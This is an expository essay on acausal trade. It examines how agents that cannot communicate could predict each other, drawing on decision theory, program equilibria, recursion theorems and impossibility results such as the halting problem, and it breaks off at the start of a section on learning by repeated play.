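# Mutual modeling in acausal trade: how agents could predict each other without an endless regress

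## What two agents must know about each other to trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each agent sacrifices something to do what the other values, because it predicts the other will do the same. In the usual examples, the agents are so far apart that no signal could ever pass between them, or they are in separate branches of a quantum multiverse. Most discussion of the idea has been informal, much of it on the web forum LessWrong. The forum's wiki entry *Acausal Trade* (2025) traces the idea to the older puzzle of how two rational players who cannot talk could cooperate when each does better by not cooperating.

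Nothing travels between the traders, so each does its part by changing something in its own surroundings that the other cares about. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, pictures agents in separate rooms, each of which holds an agent only with some probability. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up a little of what it wants to produce something that an agent elsewhere wants. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) gives a more concrete case. One agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any suffering remains. Another cares about art and lives in a world already rich in art but full of misery. If each can add 1 unit to its own goal or 100 units to the other's, both do far better when each works for the other.

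The hard part for A is predicting B, because B's choice depends on B's prediction of A. An accurate model of B therefore has to contain B's model of A, which contains B's model of A's model of B, and so on.

### The giving game

A small game shows how accurate the predictions must be. Two agents, A and B, each decide once whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Neither sees the other's choice, and they will never interact again.

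| | B gives | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A refuses | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered in 1950 and Albert Tucker named (Douglas Hofstadter, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, 1983). Whatever B does, A is 1 better off refusing, and the same holds for B. But if both refuse, they get nothing, although each would get 2 if both gave. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium of the giving game is for both to refuse.

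Suppose, however, that A treats its own choice as evidence about B's. Let g be the probability that B gives if A gives, and h the probability that B gives if A refuses. On average, A gets 3g − 1 by giving and 3h by refusing, so A does better by giving when g − h > 1/3. The difference g − h is the *dependence* of B's choice on A's. For other stakes, the threshold is the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. A high chance that B gives is no reason for A to give. If B gives with probability 0.9 whatever A does, the dependence is zero and A does better by refusing.

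One way for dependence to arise is for B to predict A's choice and copy it. Say that B predicts correctly with probability p, whichever way A chooses. B then gives with probability p if A gives and with probability 1 − p if A refuses, so the dependence is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. It exceeds 1/3 only when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.9 giving earns A 1.7 on average against 0.3 for refusing. At p = 0.6 giving earns 0.8 and refusing 1.2. If A in turn copies its prediction of B, then B faces the same sums. (In that case the two predictions are right or wrong together, since each is correct exactly when the two choices match.)

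The condition "whichever way A chooses" matters because a predictor can be right most of the time without tracking individual choices. Hofstadter once put a many-player game of this kind to twenty friends and colleagues, and by Oesterheld's account fourteen defected and six cooperated. Someone who guessed "defect" every time would have been right in 70% of cases, which is above two thirds, but the guesses would have had no connection with what any particular person did. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately for givers and refusers and then averaged. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1979), derives the general condition that this average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. In the giving game r is 1/3, which again gives 2/3. Lewis's own example set a thousand dollars against a million, so any average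 accuracy above 0.5005 is enough. The giving game is thus a fairly demanding case, and trades in which the giver gives up very little compared with what the gift is worth to the recipient could work with much less accurate predictions.

All of this matters only to an agent whose decision theory gives weight to dependence. Evidential decision theory does, because it ranks an act by the outcome expected given that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory ranks an act by its effects, and since A's choice has no effect where B is, A refuses to trade at any value of p. Lewis held this view, and Radford Neal still defends it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), with an exception for predictors that simulate a person's thoughts so faithfully that the person cannot tell whether they are the simulation. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) concludes that it would be foolish for others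 to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who will not cooperate in return. The dispute between these theories remains open. The problem of mutual modeling arises for agents that follow evidential decision theory or related theories such as functional decision theory, which also has an agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

### The mutual modeling requirement

Acausal trade requires each party to predict the other well enough and to make its choice depend on that prediction. This mutual modeling requirement has three parts, and a trade can fail at any of them.

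A must first believe that a suitable counterpart, B, may exist. A thought experiment can stipulate B, but in the cases that interest proponents, A has to infer B from general knowledge. *Acausal Trade* suggests that a superintelligent agent might reason that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so other superintelligences have probably arisen somewhere. The entry also concedes that when goals are complicated, an agent may be unable to find any specific partner with a meaningful chance of existing, and it proposes that the agent weight its favours by the probability that the recipient exists. A world large enough to contain a B that gives when A gives may also contain an agent that gives only when A refuses, which offsets B's contribution to the dependence between what A gives and what it receives. So A needs some reason to think that agents like B exist and that they are more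 common than the opposite kind.

A must also predict what B will choose. If A left all the predicting to B, A's choice would not depend on B's, and B would have no reason to give. Oesterheld describes the basic idea of acausal trade as cooperating if and only if the other agent cooperates, much as in tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games in which a player copies the other's last move. To follow this policy, an agent must predict what the other will do.

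Finally, B's choice must depend on a prediction of A's. An agent that always gives or always refuses fails this condition. So does a causal decision theorist with perfect foresight, who would know what A was going to do and refuse anyway. A common objection is that A could wait until B has committed and then back out. *Acausal Trade* answers that a capable partner predicts A's final choice, including any last-minute change of heart. This answer is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the trade depend entirely on B's accuracy, because there is no reputation, retaliation or court to enforce it.

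In the giving game, A's effective dependence is e × q × (2p − 1), where e is the probability that B exists, q is the probability that B, if it exists, copies its prediction instead of choosing on other grounds, and p is the accuracy of that prediction. If A puts both e and q at 60% and B predicts with 95% accuracy, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324, which is just short of 1/3 even though each factor alone is well above it.

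Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reaches a similar result in a much more general model, where doubt about whether others reason cooperatively has the same effect as giving them less weight from the start. Treutlein also lets agents choose how much to give. When resources have square-root returns, the gains from trade are roughly proportional to the square of the probability each agent assigns to the other, because a less probable partner is less likely to return the gift and each side also has reason to give less. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly as that probability falls.

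Having more players can make cooperation worthwhile even when their choices are only weakly dependent on one another. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, each of twenty players may either add $2 to the payoff of every other player or take $5. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff for a player if it raises the probability that each of the other nineteen cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 0.13. This is part of the appeal of reasoning about whole classes of agents at once.

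### Newcomb's problem has only one predictor

The best-known puzzle about prediction and choice is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has already examined the person and put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it expects the person to take that box alone. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the opaque box if the predictor is accurate enough. Causal decision theory favours taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box.

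The chooser in this puzzle has nothing to predict, because it already knows that the predictor exists, how accurate it is and what rule it follows to fill the box. The predictor also wants nothing from the chooser that could make the predictor's behaviour hard to foresee. In acausal trade, each agent is both chooser and predictor. The other agent forecasts what it will do, and its own forecast determines what the other agent receives.

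Lewis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner gets a million dollars if and only if the other declines a thousand. Neither prisoner has to form a belief about the other. There only needs to be some process whose outcome *could* warrant a prediction of a prisoner's choice, and the other prisoner's decision, made in the same predicament for similar reasons, is such a process. On this view, the dependence between their choices comes from the prisoners' similarity and requires no modeling. Hofstadter calls cooperation on this basis superrationality, and Oesterheld treats it as a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know already implies that their choices are correlated.

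Exact copies resemble each other closely enough to supply all the dependence a trade needs. For strangers, Neal calculates the dependence using two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged a payment to the other and must decide whether to divert a much smaller sum to themselves. Alice knows only that Sue belongs to the same population as she does, and her knowledge of that population is worth as much as having watched 2a earlier cases, half of which ended in cooperation. Her own decision counts as one further case, so the dependence is 1/(2a + 1). Neal uses the same stakes as Lewis, a thousand dollars against a million. At those stakes, evidential reasoning favours cooperating unless Alice's knowledge is worth about a thousand cases or more. In the giving game, the same formula gives a dependence above 1/3 only if her knowledge is worth fewer than two cases.

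So an agent that knows much about how its kind behaves gets little further evidence from its own choice. Neal also points out that Sue's decision is no more a prediction of Alice's than of any other embezzler's of the same type. Neal gives this as a reason to distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from Newcomb's problem, but it also shows why resemblance between strangers is not enough for acausal trade. B's choice has to respond to A in particular, or at least to some feature that distinguishes A from agents who would refuse.

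### Running, proving and generalizing

A could predict B in broadly three ways. The first is simulation, in which A runs B's program, or a full copy of B, step by step and sees what it does. Lewis called this the predictive process par excellence, and he allowed the copy to be made of atoms, bits in a computer, or even beads on an abacus. Simulation can be exact, but A needs the whole program or copy and must carry out all of B's thinking, which may include a simulation of A.

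A could instead prove something about B. It is sometimes possible to prove what a program will output by reading it, without running it, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding any particular pair. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch (2016) considers two programs called FairBots, on separate computers in separate rooms, that will print their answers at the same moment. One of them decides to cooperate after finding a proof that the other will cooperate with it, before the other has printed anything. Neither has any causal effect on the other, yet their choices are so strongly dependent that it is logically impossible for the first to cooperate while the other defects. *acausal normalcy* (2023) recommends arguments and proofs over simulations because they require much less computation, since two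 agents can each write out an argument about the other without the endless recursion of nested simulations.

The third way is for A to predict B from the kind of agent B is. A may know only that B is a powerful optimizer with certain goals, and *Acausal Trade* suggests that this could be enough. It argues that if defecting were the best policy for one agent, it would by symmetry be the best for the other, and both would end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But that argument assumes that the two agents choose alike, which A's prediction was supposed to establish. This method requires the least knowledge of B, but it is also the most likely to miss whatever made B's choice depend on A.

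### When the code is on the table

Most of the exact results about mutual prediction concern program games, in which the parties start with much more information than this. In the usual definition, given in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code as input and outputs the player's move. Theorists often treat the programs as Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, and it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among programs, meaning that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

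The simplest example is CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. In the giving game, it gives if the opponent's code matches its own symbol for symbol, and refuses otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program is refused and gets at most 0. Mutual giving is therefore a program equilibrium, but it is not an equilibrium of the underlying game, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out for the Prisoner's Dilemma in general. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, so visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

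CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in the opponent's code makes it refuse to cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) observe that a player would want its program to cooperate with many differently built programs, and they look for agents that can reason about an opponent instead of matching its text.

In a program game, the opponent's program reads what a player submits, so the submission causally affects the opponent's move and the game is not acausal trade. Even a causal decision theorist who expects to face CliqueBot should submit CliqueBot. The rules also guarantee that the opponent exists and that the code each program reads is the code that will run. An acausal trader has no such guarantees and no code to read. It has to infer from its general picture of the world that something like B exists, how B decides, and what B, starting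 from an equally indirect picture, would conclude about the trader.

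## Why mutual simulation does not end

In popular accounts of acausal trade, the traders usually simulate each other. *acausal normalcy* describes, in order to reject it, the standard story in which two civilizations run nested simulations of each other and so agree on what each will do at home. The story doesn't explain how any of the simulations would finish.

### Two programs that copy each other

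Suppose the two agents in the giving game are computer programs. Each has a complete copy of the other and decides by running that copy and giving the same answer.

- Program A: run B. If B gives, give. If B refuses, refuse.
- Program B: run A. If A gives, give. If A refuses, refuse.

This is the most literal way to cooperate if and only if the other agent cooperates. When A starts, the following happens:

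1. A's first instruction is to run B, so A starts a copy of B and pauses until it has the answer.
2. The first instruction of this copy of B is to run A, so it starts a copy of A and pauses.
3. This copy of A starts another copy of B and pauses.
4. This copy of B starts another copy of A and pauses, and so on.

Every copy waits for the one below it, and there is no lowest copy, so the original A never gets an answer. The same happens if B starts. On a real computer, each paused copy uses memory, and the program crashes when the memory runs out. With three agents, each copy has to run two others, so the number of new copies doubles at every level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call similar growth a "hydra of simulations". Their definition of a program game assigns no payoffs when the programs fail to halt against each other,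 so by that definition A and B have neither cooperated nor defected.

The two programs are consistent with both agents giving and with both refusing. If A somehow learned that B gives, A would give, and B would then be right to give. Simulation reaches neither answer, because each copy can get its answer only from the copy it simulates.

The chain ends only if some copy answers without running the other program. For example, if B always gives, A runs B, gets an answer at once, and gives too. But then B's choice doesn't depend on A's, so the mutual modeling requirement isn't met.

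### A program can contain a full description of itself

A finite program can contain a complete description of itself. A and B can therefore each contain a complete description of the other without being infinitely large, so the trouble with mutual simulation is not one of size.

Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, constructs a program that outputs its own text, using a language with only two symbols. The construction starts with a program named diag, which takes any text and produces instructions for printing that text, followed by the text itself. Given its own text, diag produces a new program that consists of instructions for printing diag, followed by diag. When the new program runs, its first part prints the text of diag and its second part applies diag to that text, which produces the new program again. The program is finite because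 it includes diag only twice, once as text to print and once as code to run.

A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, his second recursion theorem, makes the trick general. Write φₚ(x) for the output of program p on input x. For any program p that takes two inputs, there is a program q* such that, for every r,

φ_q*(r) = φₚ(q*, r).

In words, q* does with r whatever p would do with r and the full text of q*. A programmer can therefore write an instruction such as "take my own source code and count its letters", and the theorem guarantees that some program carries it out. Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem extends this to pairs. For any programs p and q that take three inputs, there are programs a* and b* such that, for every x,

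φ_a*(x) = φₚ(a*, b*, x) and φ_b*(x) = φ_q(a*, b*, x).

The programs a* and b* can each use the full text of both. So A can hold a complete description of B that includes B's complete description of A, and both descriptions can be finite. Moss asks readers, as an exercise, to write two different programs that each print the other.

These theorems do not guarantee that the programs finish. The equals sign in them means that either both sides produce the same output or neither produces any. Let p be the instruction to run b* and copy its answer, and let q be the instruction to run a* and copy its answer. Smullyan's theorem implies that both programs exist, each with the other's code, but they run forever, just as A and B do.

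The same distinction explains a result that seems to conflict with the trace above. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, used Kleene's theorem to prove that it is mathematically possible for us to be a simulation on a computer we run ourselves. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), Wolpert treats universes as kinds of computers, on the assumption that a standard program could reproduce any physical process we can observe. But a universe could go on simulating itself indefinitely, whereas a trader needs B's answer before it chooses.

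### Each would have to take longer than the other

If A and B each simulate the other step by step to the end before deciding, neither ever decides. Let t_A and t_B be the number of steps that A and B take to decide. A must run all of B's steps and then act on the result, so t_A ≥ t_B + 1. B must do the same with A, so t_B ≥ t_A + 1. Together these give t_A ≥ t_A + 2, which no finite number satisfies. A faster computer doesn't help, because the argument depends on the number of steps, not on how long each one takes.

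A might avoid this if it could work out B's decision in fewer steps than B takes. That is possible for some programs but not for all. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses the theory of computation to argue that deciders cannot in general predict even their own decisions, whether or not the world is deterministic. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes a version of Lloyd's result with a time limit: any general method for finding out what a decider will decide within time T must take longer than T for some deciders. Particular agents, including some that a trader would like to deal with, may still be easier to predict.

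### What a computing budget buys

An agent with limited computing power has to cut the chain of models off somewhere. Suppose A can run 10³⁰ operations and uses a tenth of them to model B. That model uses a tenth of its share to model A, and so on. Suppose also that the smallest workable model of either agent needs 10¹⁸ operations. The first model gets 10²⁹ operations, the second 10²⁸, and the twelfth 10¹⁸. A thirteenth would get only 10¹⁷, so A can run at most twelve levels.

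More generally, if the budget is C operations, the smallest workable model needs m, and each model gets 1/k of the operations of the one above, the number of levels is log(C/m)/log k, rounded down. Extra computing power therefore adds little depth. With k = 10, a budget a thousand times larger adds three levels. Passing on half of the operations at each level instead of a tenth would allow 39 levels, but would leave each model less for its other computation.

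Even with twelve levels, the last model is inaccurate, because it represents an agent that decides by predicting its counterpart but has too little computation left to predict anyone. It has to choose in some other way, such as by a fixed rule. If every level above it copies the choice of the level below, the result of that rule becomes A's decision.

The two agents may also use different rules. Suppose A's innermost model gives by default and B's refuses. A then gives and B refuses, so A ends up with −1 and B with 3. Both agents followed the copying policy at every level where they could, but each mispredicted the other.

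The models higher up are also slightly inaccurate. If the real B also has 10³⁰ operations, it simulates twelve levels down, while A's model of B has a tenth as many operations and simulates only eleven. The missing level makes no difference if the agents copy each other and use the same default, but it can reverse the answer if they try to outwit each other.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described such a contest in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"). In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty on a train from London to Dover. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at an earlier stop and escapes. Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had foreseen this. Moriarty would have gone to the earlier stop, but Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to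 Dover, so Moriarty would have changed plans again. *Wrestling with Complexity* (2013), a chapter in a history of game theory, quotes a passage in which Morgenstern imagines so much thinking ending in no action.

Whoever thinks exactly one level further than the other wins, and neither can know in advance who that will be. According to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, the story played a part in the creation of game theory by Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann. Game theory's solution for such contests is to choose at random. In the simplest version, the outcome depends only on whether the two men end up at the same station. If Holmes tosses a fair coin, he escapes half the time however well Moriarty understands him, and neither man has any reason to simulate the other.

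Randomizing ends the regress for enemies, but it would ruin a trade, because B's coin toss would not depend on A's choice at all.

### Scriven's unpredictable agent

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person in Holmes's position is unpredictable in principle. The argument starts from forecasts that defeat themselves once people hear of them. For example, an insurer who refuses to cover a bad driver reveals that it expects another accident, which may make the driver more careful. Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret fails against a *contrapredictive* agent, meaning one that values surprising the predictor more than getting its best option instead of its worst.

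An agent that wants to surprise its predictor can always randomize among its n options, which leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of guessing right. It does better if it can work out the prediction and choose something else. The expected gain over randomizing is u/n, where u is the value of a surprise, so the gain is largest when there are few options.

The proof assumes a rational, contrapredictive agent with at least two options. The agent must also know what information the predictor has, and be able to work out everything it implies about the agent's choice before it has to choose. Suppose the information correctly implied that the agent would take a certain option. The agent would draw the same conclusion and, being contrapredictive, take a different option, so the prediction would be false. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. Scriven argued that keeping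 the prediction secret does not help, because there is no true prediction to keep secret.

An onlooker could try to predict the agent by expecting it to do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven argued that this fails if the agent also wants to surprise the onlooker and knows what the onlooker knows. A predictor who learned something new about the agent might succeed, but only until the agent learned it too. The argument also applies to computers, since it would be easy to program one to be contrapredictive. Scriven concluded that even if physical determinism is true, it does not make every system predictable in principle.

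### Lewis and Richardson's reply

In 1966 David Lewis, who later analysed the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Jane Shelby Richardson published a reply to Scriven, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They first dismissed an easy way out, in which the predictor reaches a prediction and then reverses it. This fails because the agent duplicates whichever prediction comes last, however many times the predictor reverses. They objected instead that Scriven's argument needs a premise he never stated.

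The predictor's failure proves something only if the predictor is as good as any predictor could be. It must have perfect knowledge, calculate without error and be able to do enough calculation to finish. The agent, whom Lewis and Richardson call the avoider, must meet the same three conditions to reproduce the prediction. Both can have perfect knowledge and calculate without error. But each has to work through whatever calculation the other does, so how much each needs to do depends on how much the other does. Scriven took for granted that there is some pair of amounts with which each can finish, given the amount the other has. Lewis and Richardson call this the *Compatibility Premise*.

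They illustrate it with two diagrams. In both, the horizontal axis shows how much calculation the avoider can do and the vertical axis shows how much the predictor can do. One region contains the points where the predictor finishes, and another contains those where the avoider finishes. In the first diagram, the regions overlap at the upper right, where both parties can do plenty of calculation, and the Compatibility Premise is true. In the second, the regions never overlap, so at least one party fails to finish no matter how much calculation each can do.

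If the second diagram is right, the unpredictability disappears. When the predictor finishes its calculation and the avoider does not, the avoider never learns the prediction and cannot defy it, so the prediction comes true. When the predictor does not finish, it has to guess, but only because it could not do as much calculation as a better predictor could.

Lewis and Richardson think that the premise escaped notice because "both can do enough to finish" has two meanings. The first is that for any avoider there could be a predictor able to finish, and for any predictor there could be an avoider able to finish. They accept both claims. The second is that a single predictor and a single avoider could both finish against each other, which is the Compatibility Premise. Scriven needed one avoider whom no possible predictor could predict, but without the premise his argument shows only that every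 predictor has some avoider it cannot predict. In a note, Lewis and Richardson compare the predictor and avoider to countries in an arms race, where there may or may not be levels of armament that satisfy both countries at once.

Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider that can calculate without limit and postpones its choice until it has either reproduced the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. Such an avoider would be unpredictable. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and then neither stops until it finishes. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So the premise is false only if both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

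Lewis and Richardson do not independently prove that the premise is false. They say that they see no reason to accept it, and that its leading to Scriven's conclusion is a convincing reason to reject it. For parties who simulate each other, however, counting the steps of calculation shows that the premise is false. If each party uses all the calculation it has, the predictor needs more than the avoider has and the avoider needs more than the predictor has, so they cannot both have enough.

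Lewis and Richardson's reply applies only to an avoider who must calculate the prediction. If the predictor announces its prediction a minute before the choice, the avoider can defy it with almost no calculation. Acausal traders cannot announce anything to each other, so each must calculate what the other predicts. The amount of calculation available to each therefore matters as much as it does in Lewis and Richardson's diagrams.

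### Agents who want to be predicted

Scriven's proof does not apply to agents who have no wish to surprise anyone. Scriven granted that much behaviour is predictable even when the person knows of the prediction, and gave the rational benevolent man as an example. Two traders who copy each other are predictable in this way. The prediction "both give" would remain true even if both traders learned of it, unlike any prediction about an avoider.

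Agents still have some motive to mislead each other, though. In the giving game, each agent would get the most by refusing when the other expected it to give. A trader wants its partner to predict that it will give, so it wants an accurate prediction only if it really will give. An agent that follows evidential decision theory and believes the dependence is above 1/3 has no reason to refuse, but its partner must still establish that it is such an agent.

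The calculation still needs just as much time, and running out of time hurts traders more than avoiders. If time runs out before either agent has a prediction, an avoider has got what it wanted. Two traders in that position have no basis for giving, and they lose the trade if both default to refusing.

Unlike an avoider, which gains by calculating more than its predictor can follow, a trader can make itself easier for its partner to predict by calculating less. If B calculates little enough, A can simulate B to the end. But B then cannot simulate A to the end, so full simulation works in one direction at most.

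No method of prediction could make the Compatibility Premise true for avoiders. If a perfectly reliable predictor and an avoider both finished, the prediction would have to be correct, yet the avoider would make it false. When two agents copy each other, there is no contradiction in both finishing. They don't finish because each runs the other step by step, so both might finish if they could reach a conclusion about each other in some shorter way.

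## What has been proved impossible

A trader can predict many programs without running them to the end, but no method can predict every program. Alan Turing proved this for computers in 1936. Researchers have since proved related limits for players who read each other's code, for physical devices that predict each other, and for players who learn by watching each other. Most of the proofs rely on an agent that finds out what a predictor expects and does the opposite. Acausal traders have little reason to behave like that, so it matters which results hold without such an agent.

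### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone has written a program P that predicts agents in the giving game. P takes the code of any agent, always answers after a finite time, and is always right about whether the agent gives. It is then easy to write an agent, Contrary, that P gets wrong:

- Contrary: run P on my own code. If P answers "gives", refuse. If P answers "refuses", give.

Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own code, so Contrary is a legitimate program. P always answers, so Contrary always decides, and its decision makes P's answer false. Therefore P cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*, after a proof by Georg Cantor that has the same structure. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) compare programs of this kind to the liar paradox.

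A predictor can avoid ever being wrong if it sometimes fails to answer. Simulation works this way: it gives the right answer whenever it finishes, but it never finishes against the Contrary built around it. A predictor that always answers, such as one that simulates a billion steps and then guesses, is wrong about the Contrary built around it. That Contrary needs slightly more time than the predictor does, so a slower and more thorough predictor could get it right. But the thorough predictor has a Contrary of its own. (This fits Lewis and Richardson's doubts about the Compatibility Premise.)

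The *halting problem* is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to check its own code, then ran forever if the answer was "stops" and stopped if the answer was "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way. A trader waiting for a long calculation about its counterpart therefore has no general way to find out whether the calculation will ever finish.

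The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* applies the undecidability of the halting problem to rational choice. If a perfectly rational agent were offered a prize for saying correctly whether a given program halts, it would always choose the right answer. No program can do this for every program it is given, so no program is perfectly rational in every situation.

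### Judging a program by its behaviour

Traders care less about whether a program stops than about what it does. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. It covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs, not on how the code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

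Suppose a trader reads its counterpart's code and always reaches a decision. It gives to a certain program C and refuses any program that never answers. This trader must refuse some counterparts that behave exactly like C, because otherwise it could be used to solve the halting problem. To see why, take any program M and build a counterpart that runs M, discards the result, and then does whatever C would do. If M stops, this counterpart behaves exactly like C, so a trader that judged purely by behaviour would give to it. If M runs forever, the counterpart never answers, so the trader would refuse. The trader's choice would therefore reveal whether M stops, which no program can determine for every M.

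A counterpart can do everything a trader wants and still lose the trade because of how its code is written. CliqueBot is the extreme case, since it accepts only exact copies of its own code. A more sophisticated program can accept many more partners, but it can't accept every program that does what the trader wants unless it also accepts some that never return an answer.

### Rational machines

Game theory usually assumes that players are perfectly rational. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) asked whether a computing machine could be such a player. If the machines exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play, each can in principle work out what the other will do. But Binmore argued, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, that a machine cannot predict perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

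No decision procedure can read an opponent's procedure and always choose a best response to what the opponent will do. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) summarises the argument, to which the economist Luca Anderlini also contributed. The game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. If such a procedure existed, both players could use it, and each choice would be a best response to the other. But whatever the players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

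Letting R randomize doesn't help. Suppose R wants to match the opponent's choice. The opponent can calculate the probability that R shows heads, then show tails if it is at least one half and heads otherwise. The opponent's choice is then definite, so R's best response would be to match it with certainty, but R matches it at most half the time.

There may be no perfect procedure even for games that have an equilibrium without randomization. Suppose both players win when their coins match. An opponent that works out R's choice and shows the other side makes both players lose. R fails only because it has to cope with every possible opponent, including those that harm themselves.

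Extra computing power doesn't solve the problem if both sides have it. Fallenstein and colleagues consider machines that can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. Such a machine can predict any ordinary Turing machine, but in general it cannot predict another machine with the same oracle.

In the giving game, refusing is the best response to every counterpart, so a machine that always refuses is perfectly rational in Binmore's sense. The result applies to traders only if they want a machine that gives exactly when its counterpart gives. No machine that always reaches a decision can do this against every counterpart. If a machine T could, someone could build a counterpart that ran T and did the opposite, and the two choices would differ.

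### Rationality among the right opponents

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that agents can act rationally when they do not have to face every opponent. In the paper's model, two agents decide what to do using algorithms that are common knowledge. They can act rationally if the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and each opponent's algorithm is also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Many other combinations of games and opponents also permit rational play, but each needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational for all of them.

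This is encouraging for prediction, but it doesn't lead to trade. Mutual refusal is the only Nash equilibrium of the giving game, so agents who are rational in Canning's sense would predict each other correctly and both refuse.

The need for a particular algorithm also creates a problem in games with more than one equilibrium. Nachbar notes that Canning's restrictions include rules for choosing among equilibria, and that different rules lead to different restrictions. Suppose two traders could profit from either of two exchanges, but only if both carry out the same one. If one trader's algorithm selects the first exchange and the other's selects the second, neither gains, although each would have gained with a partner using the same algorithm as itself.

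*Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini, 1995) shows how communication can help computable players in games where both prefer the same outcome. With one round of free communication before play, and with computable disturbances to the players' strategies, only the best outcome for both survives as an equilibrium. Acausal traders cannot communicate before play.

### Devices that infer each other

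*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved a limit that does not depend on the laws of physics or on how much a device can compute, so it applies even to devices more powerful than Turing machines. An *inference device* in this theory consists of the way someone sets it up and the yes-or-no conclusion it reaches. One device infers another if it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "does the other conclude yes?" and a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "does the other conclude no?" Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

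Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. If devices A and B could, we could set up A to answer "does B conclude yes?", so that its conclusion always matched B's. We could also set up B to answer "does A conclude no?", so that its conclusion was always the opposite of A's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur at once, and the two conclusions would then have to be both the same and opposite.

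Wolpert illustrates this with a grid of particle pairs. Each pair has one purple and one yellow particle, and each particle's spin points up or down. The purple device's setup is a choice of row, and its conclusion is the purple spin. The yellow device's setup is a choice of column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, some row must contain only matching spins. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, some column must contain only opposite spins. These conditions cannot both hold, because the spins in the pair where the row and column cross would have to both match and differ.

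One device contradicts the other because it answers the negative question. Traders who copy each other don't need to do that.

Wolpert's definition of inference excludes even the easiest case of acausal trade, which is between exact copies in the same circumstances. To infer its copy, A would need a setup that makes its conclusion the opposite of the copy's. No such setup exists, because the two always reach the same conclusion. A therefore cannot infer its copy by this definition, even though the dependence between them is 1. The theorem leaves open mutual inference between devices that are not distinguishable, and Wolpert says it can occur. Traders whose reasoning has enough in common might be such devices, because some combinations of their states of mind would never arise together.

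Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can reproduce another's conclusion however that other device is set up, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program on any input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. But a trader only needs to know what its counterpart will do in their actual situation.

### Learning to predict by playing

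Players can also try to learn about each other by playing the same game repeatedly and watching each other's moves. Acausal traders never see each other's moves, so impossibility results about such learning apply to them only if the difficulty does not come from the watching itself.

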